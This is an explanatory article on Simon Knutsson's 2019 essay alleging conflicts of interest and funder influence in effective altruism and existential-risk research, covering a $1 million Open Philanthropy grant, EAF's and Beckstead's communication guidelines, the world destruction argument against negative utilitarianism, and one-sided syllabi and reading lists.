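# Simon Knutsson's essay on conflicts of interest and funder influence in effective altruism and existential-risk research

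## Who Simon Knutsson is and what his essay argues

The Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson published the essay "Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them" on his website on 16 October 2019. In it he accuses a small circle of organisations and Oxford-affiliated philosophers of using money, connections and private agreements to promote their own ideas about the value of the future and keep rival ideas out of view. He thinks this has a corrupting influence on research, teaching and public debate. Knutsson began writing the essay in 2017 and last updated it on 1 July 2022. Material added after publication includes questions he sent to a funder in autumn 2019 and an apology for one claim he had got wrong.

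Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Part of the movement works on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many people who do this work accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, or in some versions the main one. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. S-risks and existential risks only partly overlap, because humanity could survive and spread but still cause enormous suffering.

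Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to reducing suffering. A view can be more or less suffering-focused, as Knutsson and Vinding (2024) explain in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, and many of these views allow that rights, virtues or happiness also matter. Future pessimism is the belief that the future will probably contain more disvalue than value. Because this belief is partly a forecast, a person can hold a suffering-focused view without being a future pessimist. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can still be a future pessimist if they expect enough suffering.

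### The disagreement about the future

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019, had argued in his doctoral dissertation that if humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the long future would be vast and good on balance, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction has more expected value than almost anything one could do for people alive today. Knutsson attributes similar views, with some hedging, to Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, three other philosophers at Oxford.

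In *My moral view* (2023), Knutsson writes that nothing has positive value in itself, that "an empty world is the best possible world", and that the future will almost certainly be appalling. On that view, a bigger future mostly means more victims, with no happiness to offset their suffering. He published this summary four years after the essay, but he had denied the existence of positive well-being in earlier work. Few people go that far, and Knutsson and Vinding themselves call the denial controversial and unnecessary for a suffering-focused view. Knutsson does not conclude that one may do anything to reduce suffering. He rejects the need for an overarching moral theory and treats being honest and considerate as no less basic to morality than good consequences.

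What people write about pessimism about the future can affect where money goes. A donor who came to expect a bad future would have much less reason to pay for preventing extinction and more reason to pay for making whatever future arrives less terrible.

### The World Destruction Argument

Knutsson's main academic contribution to this debate is *The World Destruction Argument*, published online by the philosophy journal *Inquiry* on 29 August 2019, seven weeks before the essay appeared. He had posted a draft in September 2017. The paper addresses the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. The objection is that the theory would require anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so, which would be monstrous, so the theory must be wrong. Ingemar Hedenius made this argument in Swedish in 1955, and R. N. Smart in English in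 1958. Ord repeated it in a 2013 essay, adding that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means".

Knutsson compares two theories. Let P be the total positive well-being that results from an act and N the total negative well-being, or suffering.

- Negative utilitarianism: an act is right if and only if no available alternative gives a smaller N.
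- Traditional (or classical) utilitarianism: an act is right if and only if no available alternative gives a larger P − N.

The objection relies on the fact that killing everyone on Earth might bring N down to zero. But suppose someone could kill everyone and put other beings in their place. With invented figures, leaving humanity alone might give P = 100 and N = 40, while replacing it gives P = 300 and N = 90. The traditional utilitarian total rises from 60 to 210, so if these are the only two options, traditional utilitarianism requires the killing. Negative utilitarianism forbids it, because suffering would more than double. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, and Knutsson complains that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while they keep citing its counterpart against negative utilitarianism. He adds that even if the world were already a paradise without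 suffering, traditional utilitarianism would favour killing its inhabitants if their successors would be slightly happier in total.

Knutsson considers several replies open to both traditional and negative utilitarians, and asks whether any works better for the traditional side. One is that the killing would not be so objectionable. He thinks this reply works better for negative utilitarians, because people already accept some killing to prevent harm, such as euthanizing injured animals or a police officer shooting an attacker, whereas killing to create extra happiness has no such familiar defence. Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. If only humans died, more wild animals might exist and suffer, and if all sentient life died, it could evolve again, but extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering into space. An artificial intelligence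 capable of killing everyone might also go on to create vast numbers of sentient beings, which would make it a terrible tool for a negative utilitarian but conceivably a useful one for a traditional utilitarian. He judges the two theories about equally vulnerable to the objection. The last reply is that a good utilitarian would cultivate a character that rules out mass killing. Knutsson answers that both camps can say this, and that the act itself would still be right by either theory's standard.

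Knutsson claims to have shown that the prospect of world destruction gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, not that negative utilitarianism is true. His discussion of what would be best in practice is the least developed part, since he offers no probabilities and leaves it to his opponents to show a difference. Even Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a paper against negative utilitarianism, accepts the central point. He grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism and so do little to decide between the two. He then offers new objections that he believes have no such counterparts, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* disputes.

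### Who held which post in 2019

The charge of a conflict of interest depends on who worked where. A conflict of interest exists when someone's personal or institutional stake could bias a judgement they are trusted to make. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2019 and is now Coefficient Giving. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the movement's main online forum. In 2016, CEA described 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, as one of its largely autonomous teams. Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), worked on s-risks and later became the Center on Long-Term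 Risk.

The board seats in the table come from *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*, and Beckstead's job title from *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*. Knutsson is the source for the posts at FHI, 80,000 Hours and EAF, and he took the FHI affiliations from the institute's website.

| Person | Open Philanthropy | CEA | FHI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Program officer for effective altruism | US board | Research associate | |
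| Claire Zabel | Grant investigator | UK trustee | | |
| William MacAskill | | Chair of US board, UK trustee | On team page | President of 80,000 Hours |
| Toby Ord | | UK trustee | On team page | |
| Hilary Greaves | | US board | On team page | |
| Nick Bostrom | | | Founding director | |
| Carl Shulman | | | On team page | |
| Stefan Torges, Jonas Vollmer | | | | Co-executive directors of EAF |

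Open Philanthropy supplied roughly two-thirds of CEA's funding, and its employees helped to govern CEA and choose its head. Five people filled all the seats on CEA's two boards, and two of them worked for Open Philanthropy. Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area and was the investigator for a $2.5 million grant to CEA, according to Open Philanthropy's write-up, *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)*. He was also the investigator for a later grant of £2 million. When CEA looked for a new executive director in 2019, Beckstead and MacAskill sat on the search committee. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, advised the committee extensively, and he and Zabel both contributed to its final recommendation, according to CEA's announcement, *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director*. CEA's operations staff also did work for 80,000 Hours and,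 to a lesser extent, for FHI. Open Philanthropy made grants towards an Oxford office for CEA to share with FHI and two other organisations.

None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires investigators to report relevant relationships internally before a grant is approved, rather than banning grants to acquaintances, because Open Philanthropy reasons that a ban would rule out some of its best opportunities. For at least one later grant to CEA, it set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. But since August 2017 it has generally not published relationship disclosures, so an outsider reading a grant page usually cannot tell what the investigator declared or what anyone did about it.

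EAF's case differs from CEA's because nobody in the table held a post at both EAF and Open Philanthropy. Knutsson sees a mainly intellectual stake there. Beckstead, one of two investigators for a grant to EAF, had defended a view about the future that suffering-focused writers dispute. Whether that counts as a conflict of interest is debatable. Open Philanthropy's later summary of its policy describes conflicts between "private interests" and official duties, and its examples are gifts, investments, relatives, friends and outside posts, not philosophical commitments. Funders hire programme staff partly for their convictions, so a rule against acting on convictions would disqualify most of them. Knutsson's worry is narrower and harder to dismiss. He suspects that a funder's employee may have used a grant to influence what other people write about a question on which that employee had taken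 sides.

### Knutsson's background and stake

Knutsson had worked in these circles himself. He began volunteering for GiveWell, an organisation that searches for cost-effective charities, in 2008 and became a research analyst there in 2010, when, as he recalls, it had four staff. He later chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which does similar work for animal charities, led Sweden's political party for animals, and worked as a researcher at FRI. By 2019 he was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, supervised by Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist. In his paper, he lists both among the philosophers who have endorsed the world destruction objection. He has since worked part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering, which published the reply to Gustafsson.

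Knutsson had a stake in the dispute. The guidelines he objects to discourage the kind of writing he does, and one of the incidents he reports concerns *The World Destruction Argument*, which he began while FRI employed him. In July 2019, after criticising the guidelines, he asked FRI to remove him from its website. His own moral views also lose influence if future pessimism is discussed less. He is open about most of this in the essay, and says that publishing it may harm his academic career. His involvement also let him see documents and messages that outsiders did not, so his account should not be dismissed entirely. The texts he quotes are stronger evidence than his guesses about why people acted as they did.

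### What he claims and what he asks for

Knutsson describes a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to EAF and two then-unpublished sets of guidelines on writing about the long-term future as perhaps his most important example. He also cites private efforts to influence what other people wrote, MacAskill's description of himself as a co-founder of effective altruism, and one-sided syllabi, reading lists and citations. He calls MacAskill's use of a ghostwriter a less important point; the ghostwriter says he wrote only website text and some letters. Knutsson also includes a claim on Bostrom's CV about a Swedish academic record, which he calls "barely worth bringing up" except as part of a pattern.

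Knutsson says he does not have conclusive evidence for every item, and that he includes some only because they look troubling enough for others to examine. He does not attribute malicious intentions to anyone at EAF or FRI, and he describes most of the people he has worked with in effective altruism as nice. He writes that he doubts or suspects something when he is unsure, and states it outright only when he feels confident. He is less restrained elsewhere, for instance when he says that some of these philosophers would rank near the top of his list of the people he trusts least.

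Throughout the essay, Knutsson claims that the behaviour is abnormal and that he has not seen anything like it to the same extent outside these circles. He gives little support for this beyond his own experience. He does not compare effective altruism with other small academic fields that depend on a single large donor, or with how philosophers in other schools cite their friends, so a reader could accept every document he quotes and still doubt that effective altruism is unusual.

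Knutsson proposes continuing outside scrutiny, perhaps by journalists, so that fear of bad publicity gives powerful people a reason to behave better. He also wants donors, staff and supporters to demand answers to the questions that Open Philanthropy and EAF declined to answer for him, and he hopes that people who know of other private agreements will speak up. He does not expect many to, because public critics of these organisations may lose the chance of a job or grant from them. He also fears that his essay will mainly teach people to hide such things better.

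## The $1 million grant and the two communication guidelines

Knutsson's main example covers events from March to December 2019. EAF wrote guidelines for people who discuss the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective, and Beckstead wrote companion guidelines for the larger group of longtermists who mainly want to prevent extinction. Open Philanthropy made its grant to EAF that summer.

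| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | EAF writes the first version of its guidelines |
| 3 July | Beckstead last updates his guidelines |
| July | Open Philanthropy awards EAF $1,000,000 over two years, with Beckstead and Claire Zabel as investigators |
| 18 July | Stefan Torges of EAF sends Knutsson both documents |
| 26 July | Torges asks Knutsson about changing the title or abstract of his paper |
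| 29 July | Knutsson, having criticised the guidelines, proposes that FRI remove him from its website |
| 10 September | EAF revises its guidelines |
| 16 October | Knutsson publishes his essay |
| 31 October to 8 November | Knutsson questions Open Philanthropy and EAF, which decline to answer |
| 23 December | EAF posts its plans for 2020 and announces that it is making the guidelines public |

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the month of the grant but not the day. It is therefore unclear whether the grant came before or after Torges sent Knutsson the guidelines.

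### What EAF asked of suffering-focused writers

The version of 10 September is the earliest one now public. In it, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, start from the fear that someone who reads about future suffering might try to cause human extinction. They consider three beliefs dangerous in combination, and call the combination NNT:

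- **Negative future:** on its current course, civilisation will probably produce more disvalue than value.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** one should always maximise expected value as one sees it, even against common-sense rules and the views of most other people.
- **Taking ideas seriously:** one should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

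The first belief is future pessimism. Someone who holds only this belief might just write a gloomy book, but someone who holds all three might sabotage efforts to prevent extinction. The EAF authors write that they already discourage naive unilateralism and do not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which they regard as a core idea of effective altruism. They therefore reason that if they advocate pessimism less, fewer people will end up holding all three beliefs.

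EAF would prefer less advocacy of pessimism even from a writer with excellent grounds for expecting a bad future, because this argument does not depend on pessimism being false.

Vollmer and colleagues want writers to follow the advice everywhere, from personal blogs and meetups to scholarly publications. They recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They ask writers to reconsider publishing a text if its core makes destroying the world a salient option or presents raising extinction risk as praiseworthy. Writers can instead circulate such work privately among researchers. That part of the document links to *The World Destruction Argument*, apparently as an example of risky content.

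Writers who still want to discuss the fundamental questions should "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, mention how widely effective altruists accept them. The suggested reading on moral questions includes Beckstead's dissertation and texts by Shulman, Bostrom, MacAskill, Greaves and Ord. On how the future will turn out, it includes two pieces on why the future might be good, one of them by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The EAF authors leave the choice of sources to each writer's judgement. They also write, "We do not ask you to lie or distort your views," and want writers to choose honesty where it conflicts with cooperation.

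The safeguard rules out false statements but does little to prevent omissions. A writer who expects a terrible future can discuss only practical measures without lying, and readers may never learn why the writer thinks those measures matter so much. It is also unclear how much pressure writers felt to comply. Knutsson understood from a conversation with Torges that the guidelines bound people whom EAF employed or funded, but in the September text EAF only encourages writers to follow them and threatens action only over violence.

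### What Beckstead asked of other longtermists

The companion text, Beckstead's (2019) *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, has endorsements from Open Philanthropy, CEA, 80,000 Hours, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman endorsed it as individuals. The Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford, is not on the list. Torges asked Knutsson whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, and compared this with the institute's own reservations.

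Beckstead asks authors to acknowledge that humanity might avoid extinction and still end up with a badly flawed future, perhaps one with a great deal of suffering. He lists possible causes, such as failures to align AI systems with human values, conflict between advanced AI systems, and a single dominant power with poor principles. He also asks authors to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, for example that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average.

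Beckstead explains that one recommendation, that authors discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms, appears in bold because it matters especially to EAF. He makes it on the condition that the author is comfortable doing so, the audience is receptive, and the author follows EAF's guidelines. He also suggests that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism consider asking someone familiar with s-risks, such as Vollmer or his co-author Lukas Gloor, for feedback.

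Beckstead tells authors to choose truth over cooperation when the two conflict, and he is more specific about this than EAF. He does not want them to overstate how plausible an idea is, support proposals they find unpromising, or cite work they think does not deserve to be cited.

Both documents contain nearly the same passage against violence, with the same examples. Robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause clearly violates the rule, while stealing a laptop for one is wrong but not covered because it is not violent. EAF credits Beckstead with these examples in a footnote, so he certainly contributed to EAF's text. The footnote does not show whether he also contributed to the advice on pessimism, but Knutsson gathered from a conversation that he did.

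### Whether the trade was even

EAF presented the two guidelines as mutually beneficial. In his message of 18 July, as Knutsson quotes it, Torges conceded that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, he expected more widely read authors to take EAF's concerns into account. EAF had already given input on important 80,000 Hours content and on Ord's forthcoming book on existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to EAF's research retreat in May.

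A reader who commented on EAF's plans for 2020 was at first pleased to learn of Beckstead's guidelines, but then doubted that the two sides had made comparable concessions. The commenter argued that people who weigh happiness and suffering equally already have reason to fear a future full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning such a future. Suffering-focused writers had to cite arguments against their own moral views and soften their arguments against rival ones. The commenter also asked whether Beckstead mentioned negative utilitarianism or the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no comparable reason to create happy ones.

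The Effective Altruism Foundation replied that both texts recommend moral uncertainty and attention to the other side's arguments. It said that balanced writing would win over more effective altruists than its earlier material had. It also said that most of the feedback was positive and that it could drop the guidelines if they worked badly. The commenter agreed that the arrangement might be fair but still saw a difference in how each side treated the other's concerns.

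Beckstead's text names neither of the two views the commenter asked about. But the commenter was a little too hard on it, since an author who admits to assuming that flourishing future generations have great value has flagged the premise that many suffering-focused philosophers reject. The imbalance is that EAF recommends that its side avoid saying the future could be bad overall, while Beckstead doesn't ask his side to stop saying it could be astronomically good. He asks them to add qualifications to their case, but EAF asks its writers to leave out much of theirs. In exchange, EAF got a better hearing from authors with far more readers. That could be a good deal for someone who cares mostly about practical work on s-risks, but it was a poor one for someone like Knutsson, who wants people to debate pessimism openly.

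### Three contacts that Knutsson objects to

EAF says it sent the guidelines to the most active authors. Knutsson describes three contacts with writers or academics that he found troubling.

On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which the journal had accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused. The paper was already in copy-editing, and he told Torges that he reacted negatively to the question. Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson says that another person also suggested a change after acceptance, which did not bother him much. He says Torges's question bothered him because it came from the head of an organisation that had just made an arrangement with Beckstead.

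Knutsson had also told Torges about a philosophy professor's seminar called "Pessimism about the Future". The professor planned to argue that one could reasonably believe extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson does not know what Torges said, and writes that a warning about how extremists might read the argument would have been fine.

In the last case, someone posted a question about replacement thought experiments on the EA Forum on 6 September, quoting Knutsson's paper. Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken with the poster shortly beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

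Knutsson is the only source for all three contacts. The paper appeared under its original title, and the forum post was published. He reports no outcome for the approach to the professor, but worries that such contacts may be attempts to silence people or get them to edit their work. He calls this censorship in a heading of his essay, which goes further than the evidence. But the first and last contacts closely fit the advice in the guidelines, which suggests that EAF's managers tried to apply it to academic philosophy as well as to their own publications. The question about Knutsson's endorsement is more awkward for Open Philanthropy than any of the three contacts, because Torges apparently expected Beckstead, who worked for EAF's funder, to want to know whether Knutsson, a doctoral student in Stockholm, would endorse the guidelines.

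### Was violence the real worry?

Knutsson does not believe that fear of violence was the whole motive. He argues that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom have done a lot to promote utilitarianism or similar thinking, and that critics have long objected that such theories can require killing. He recalls a young effective altruist whose career goal was a "hedonic shockwave", which Knutsson took to mean filling the reachable universe with pleasure, perhaps destroying the Earth in the process. He thinks that if these philosophers were worried about moral theories that lead to killing, they would be just as nervous about their own. He suspects that they mainly fear killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future, and that Beckstead may have seen the grant as a chance to weaken a rival view.

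Knutsson's point about consistency has some force. If NNT described a very good future instead of a negative one, its other two beliefs could still lead someone to commit violence to secure that future. Beckstead does warn his own side that naive consequentialism can cause real harm, particularly in discussions of cosmic stakes, and he recommends reading on moral uncertainty and the risks of acting alone. But he does not suggest that they talk less about how good the future could be.

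EAF gives reasons for the guidelines besides Beckstead's interests, and these would concern a suffering-focused organisation even if no funder cared. Vollmer and colleagues argue that an attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire and could increase suffering. They add that it would ruin the reputation of everyone who works on s-risks and shut them out of research on AI alignment. The concern was not new, since the document lists a 2014 text by the suffering-focused writer Brian Tomasik on being nice to other value systems. However, Vollmer and colleagues say they know of no specific instance of wrongful aggression, so the guidelines were a precaution rather than a response to a known case.

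Part of what Knutsson suspects is EAF's stated position. EAF says it wants to avoid harm to people with other values, including those who hope for as positive a future as possible. A critic of the essay in the forum thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* found guidelines against encouraging people to end the world very reasonable. Few would disagree, but EAF also discouraged a forecast that many people could accept without wanting to end the world. No document supports Knutsson's further suspicion that Beckstead used the danger of violence as a pretext.

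### What the grant had to do with it

On its grant page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work because it believed that speculative, suffering-focused ideas could be counterproductive without careful communication. "A major purpose" of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees in the area to put greater emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. EAF staff reviewed the page before publication. The page does not mention the guidelines, though they are an obvious example of the approach it describes.

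In December, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) itself connected the grant to the guidelines. It wrote that it had worked with Beckstead to develop them, and that it expected its own set to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, "including the Open Philanthropy Project's grant". In the guidelines, EAF's managers also list better access to large donors among the expected benefits of cooperation. Spread evenly over two years, the $1 million grant would have equalled about half of EAF's $994,000 budget for 2020.

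By the two organisations' own accounts, the funder wanted EAF to communicate differently and used the grant to encourage it, the funder's employee helped develop the guidelines, and EAF expected them to help with funding. The evidence that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines is thin. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without them. He also says someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them. He quotes neither conversation. The order of events does not settle the question, because EAF first wrote its guidelines about four months before the grant and could have done so on its own initiative or with the funder's wishes in mind. Vollmer and colleagues write that Beckstead produced his guidelines in response to theirs.

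In e-mails posted on 10 November, Knutsson (2019) asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended, explicitly or implicitly, on EAF writing or distributing guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. A communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page. In an exchange posted two days later, Knutsson (2019) asked Torges whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had said that guidelines would make a grant more likely or larger, and whether Beckstead had wanted EAF to recommend his dissertation. Torges replied first that he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarised the replies because neither correspondent had given him permission to publish them.

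People often decline to answer hostile critics, so the refusal doesn't show whether there was a condition. But it fits poorly with the two organisations' professed commitment to openness, and if there was no condition, they could easily have said so.

Knutsson lost access to the July version of EAF's guidelines, and EAF would not give him a copy. He gathers that EAF revised the text after he complained, and thinks it may have softened the language. He asked Torges whether the earlier version had told writers to "strongly consider" citing certain works, but got no answer. The public text is therefore later than both the grant and his criticism. Readers cannot tell from it how firmly EAF discouraged pessimism when Open Philanthropy made the grant, or whether the guidelines already included the promise not to ask for lies.

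A formal condition may matter less than Knutsson's questions imply. A grantee that knows what its funder wants can act on it without any explicit demand. Funders often support changes of approach, usually without scandal. This case was more troubling because the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wanted the guidelines to shape what people outside both organisations published, including university employees, while readers had no way of knowing the guidelines existed. EAF conceded part of this in December, when it listed the handling of the guidelines among its mistakes for the year and said it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner.

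The arrangement outlasted the grant's two-year term. The Center on Long-Term Risk, EAF's successor, planned to evaluate the guidelines at the end of 2020 but postponed doing so. According to *CLR’s Annual Report 2021* (2021), it then talked to Open Philanthropy staff and extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. By that time it credited its good financial position mainly to another funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, so the 2019 grant alone cannot explain why it kept the guidelines. But Open Philanthropy evidently still had a say in the decision. In the same report, the Center wrote that drawing attention to s-risks could itself be harmful and that much of its research therefore remained unpublished.

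## One-sided reading lists, and the claims about Bostrom and MacAskill

Knutsson sees the two guidelines as a late example of a long-standing practice. He thinks philosophers at CEA and FHI had spent years steering students and donors towards texts by themselves and their colleagues, and away from rival views. The readings EAF suggested, many of them by the same authors, fit his description. This part of his case is easier to check than his account of the grant, because most of the texts are public.

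### The syllabus section on the far future

CEA compiled a syllabus for academics who want to teach effective altruism, mainly in philosophy or political theory. Wise (2018), in *EA syllabi and teaching materials*, credits what is probably the same document to Stefan Schubert and to Pablo Stafforini, who worked for CEA. Knutsson reproduces the seven-item reading list from the syllabus's section on the far future and existential risk.

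| Reading | Author's seat at CEA in 2019 | Author's tie to FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* | US board | Research associate |
| Bostrom, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* | | Founding director |
| Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* | | Founding director |
| Greaves, *Population Axiology* | US board | On team page |
| Matheny, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* | | Past affiliation |
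| Ord, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* | UK trustee | On team page |
| Rees, *This Crime Against Future Generations* | | |

Knutsson writes that CEA trustees wrote half of these texts, but they wrote three of the seven. Half would be correct for the authors, since three of the six held a seat at CEA. The FHI column supports him better. People with a past or present tie to the institute wrote everything on the list except a newspaper article by the astronomer Martin Rees. However, the positions shown are from 2019, and the newest dated reading is from 2015, so some authors may not yet have joined CEA's boards when the compilers chose the texts.

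The compilers introduce this section of the list by saying that future lives matter greatly, and they call it "a natural conclusion" that one should try to shape the far future and prevent extinction. They also promise to cover population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Greaves's survey is the obvious reading for that. Knutsson accepts that she is introducing the subject rather than defending a view, but he complains that she leaves out pessimistic philosophers such as David Benatar, Christoph Fehige and Clark Wolf. Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Fehige holds that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good, and Wolf thinks that decisions about population should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation. All three are professors, so the compilers could easily have found their work. Adding any one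 of them would have prompted students to ask whether a long future would be good at all.

Knutsson found the same authors in other introductory material. In September 2016 Stafforini told him by e-mail that MacAskill had asked for a reading list for a wealthy philanthropist, and that Stafforini had since decided to expand it. Stafforini thought the list gave EAF too little space and asked for feedback, which suggests he was not trying to keep EAF's ideas out. Knutsson suggested an essay on s-risks by Brian Tomasik. Stafforini replied that he had added it, but Knutsson did not see it when he checked later, most recently in March 2018. Knutsson does not accuse Stafforini of removing it.

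People who were not pessimists complained too. In late 2017 Michael Plant, then a doctoral student in philosophy, called an 80,000 Hours essay on the long-term future "woefully one-sided" because its summary of the debate included only philosophers who agreed with its author. Plant was defending the view that we should make people happy rather than create happy people. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has conceded something similar about the second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*. *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (Dalton, 2018) presented the book as an overview of the movement's key ideas. Its part on the long-term future consisted of one text by Jess Whittlestone and one by Beckstead. In *Our mistakes*, a list of its errors, CEA admits that the book emphasised CEA's longtermist view and contained little about why many effective altruists prioritise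 global health or animals. That concession is about the balance between causes, whereas Knutsson wants a better balance between views about whether the future will be good.

### Two publications from 2017

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) is a report for diplomats and policymakers, funded by Finland's foreign ministry. According to Knutsson, the project was at least at one time part of CEA. The ethics section begins with an argument by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because only the second would end a history that might otherwise last another billion years. The report then cites Bostrom for the same expected-value argument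 that Beckstead makes in his dissertation. It acknowledges "persisting reasonable disagreement about ethics" and warns against overconfidence.

Knutsson correctly points out that their note on this disagreement cites only Beckstead's dissertation, but he does not mention that the note directs readers to chapters 3 to 8 for "in-depth discussion of some possible counter-arguments". A diplomat who looked up those chapters would find objections, but only as described by a philosopher who rejects them. The Global Priorities Project also gives an argument that does not depend on Bostrom. If fairness requires us to leave later generations as well off as ourselves, then extinction is a gross violation, because it leaves them nothing. Many of the philosophers Knutsson wants to see cited would reject this argument too, on the grounds that people who never exist lose nothing.

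Knutsson also criticises a paper in the journal *Health Security*. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate what it would cost to save a year of life by reducing the risk that biological weapons cause human extinction. They divide the cost of a measure by N × L × R, where:

- N is the expected number of such catastrophes in a century.
- L is the number of life-years that each would destroy.
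- R is the share of the risk that the measure removes.

For extinction, they set L at about 10<sup>16</sup>, assuming that humanity would otherwise continue for 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion. If $250 billion of spending reduces the risk by 1 per cent and N is between 0.0005 and 0.02, a range they base on a survey, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5.

The result depends heavily on counting all those future years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that some people would exclude or discount future generations, but they defend counting them because "most of the in-depth philosophical work" gives their lives no less inherent value. Knutsson objects that they do not mention opposing views, but they do so in that same sentence. They appear to cite James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct*, which argues that, from an impersonal standpoint, it is hard to say why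 humanity should die out later rather than sooner. Knutsson may have missed this citation because, from number 41 onwards, the reference numbers in the online text are one higher than in the list. The mismatch would also explain why he thought they were citing a paper on the lifespan of the biosphere to support a moral claim.

He has a better case against the word "most". Someone can believe that future people's welfare matters as much as ours and still deny that we have reason to create extra happy people. Tyler Cowen's paper against discounting, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, addresses only whether future welfare should count for less. To get so large a loss from extinction, they also need to assume it is good for all those future people to exist. Someone pessimistic about the future might accept the size of L but count it as a gain.

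Millett and Snyder-Beattie do repeat the calculation with discount rates of 1 to 5 per cent. Preventing extinction still beats preventing small attacks, but on their two more conservative estimates of the risk it no longer beats ordinary healthcare. This is useful for a policymaker who cares mainly about the next few decades. It does not address Knutsson's objection, because discounting reduces the value of the future without establishing whether that value is positive.

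### Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism

Knutsson is harshest about an essay that Ord posted on his own website in February 2013. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, addresses friends in effective altruism who are tempted by the theory and tries to convince them that it is a "non-starter". He argues against four versions:

- **Absolute:** only suffering counts. Ord objects that a believer would not care if a joyful utopia lost almost all its happiness, as long as nobody suffered.
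- **Lexical:** happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering. A believer would have to give up the joys of utopia to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn.
- **Lexical threshold:** some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Ord imagines going from extreme agony down to a pinprick in barely noticeable steps. If each step makes the suffering only finitely less bad, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. The believer therefore has to accept a strange jump somewhere.
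- **Weak:** suffering counts more than happiness. Ord doubts that there is a common scale on which this makes sense. If the scale is how much each contributes to a person's own well-being, the theory can forbid a trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness even when everyone would gain from it.

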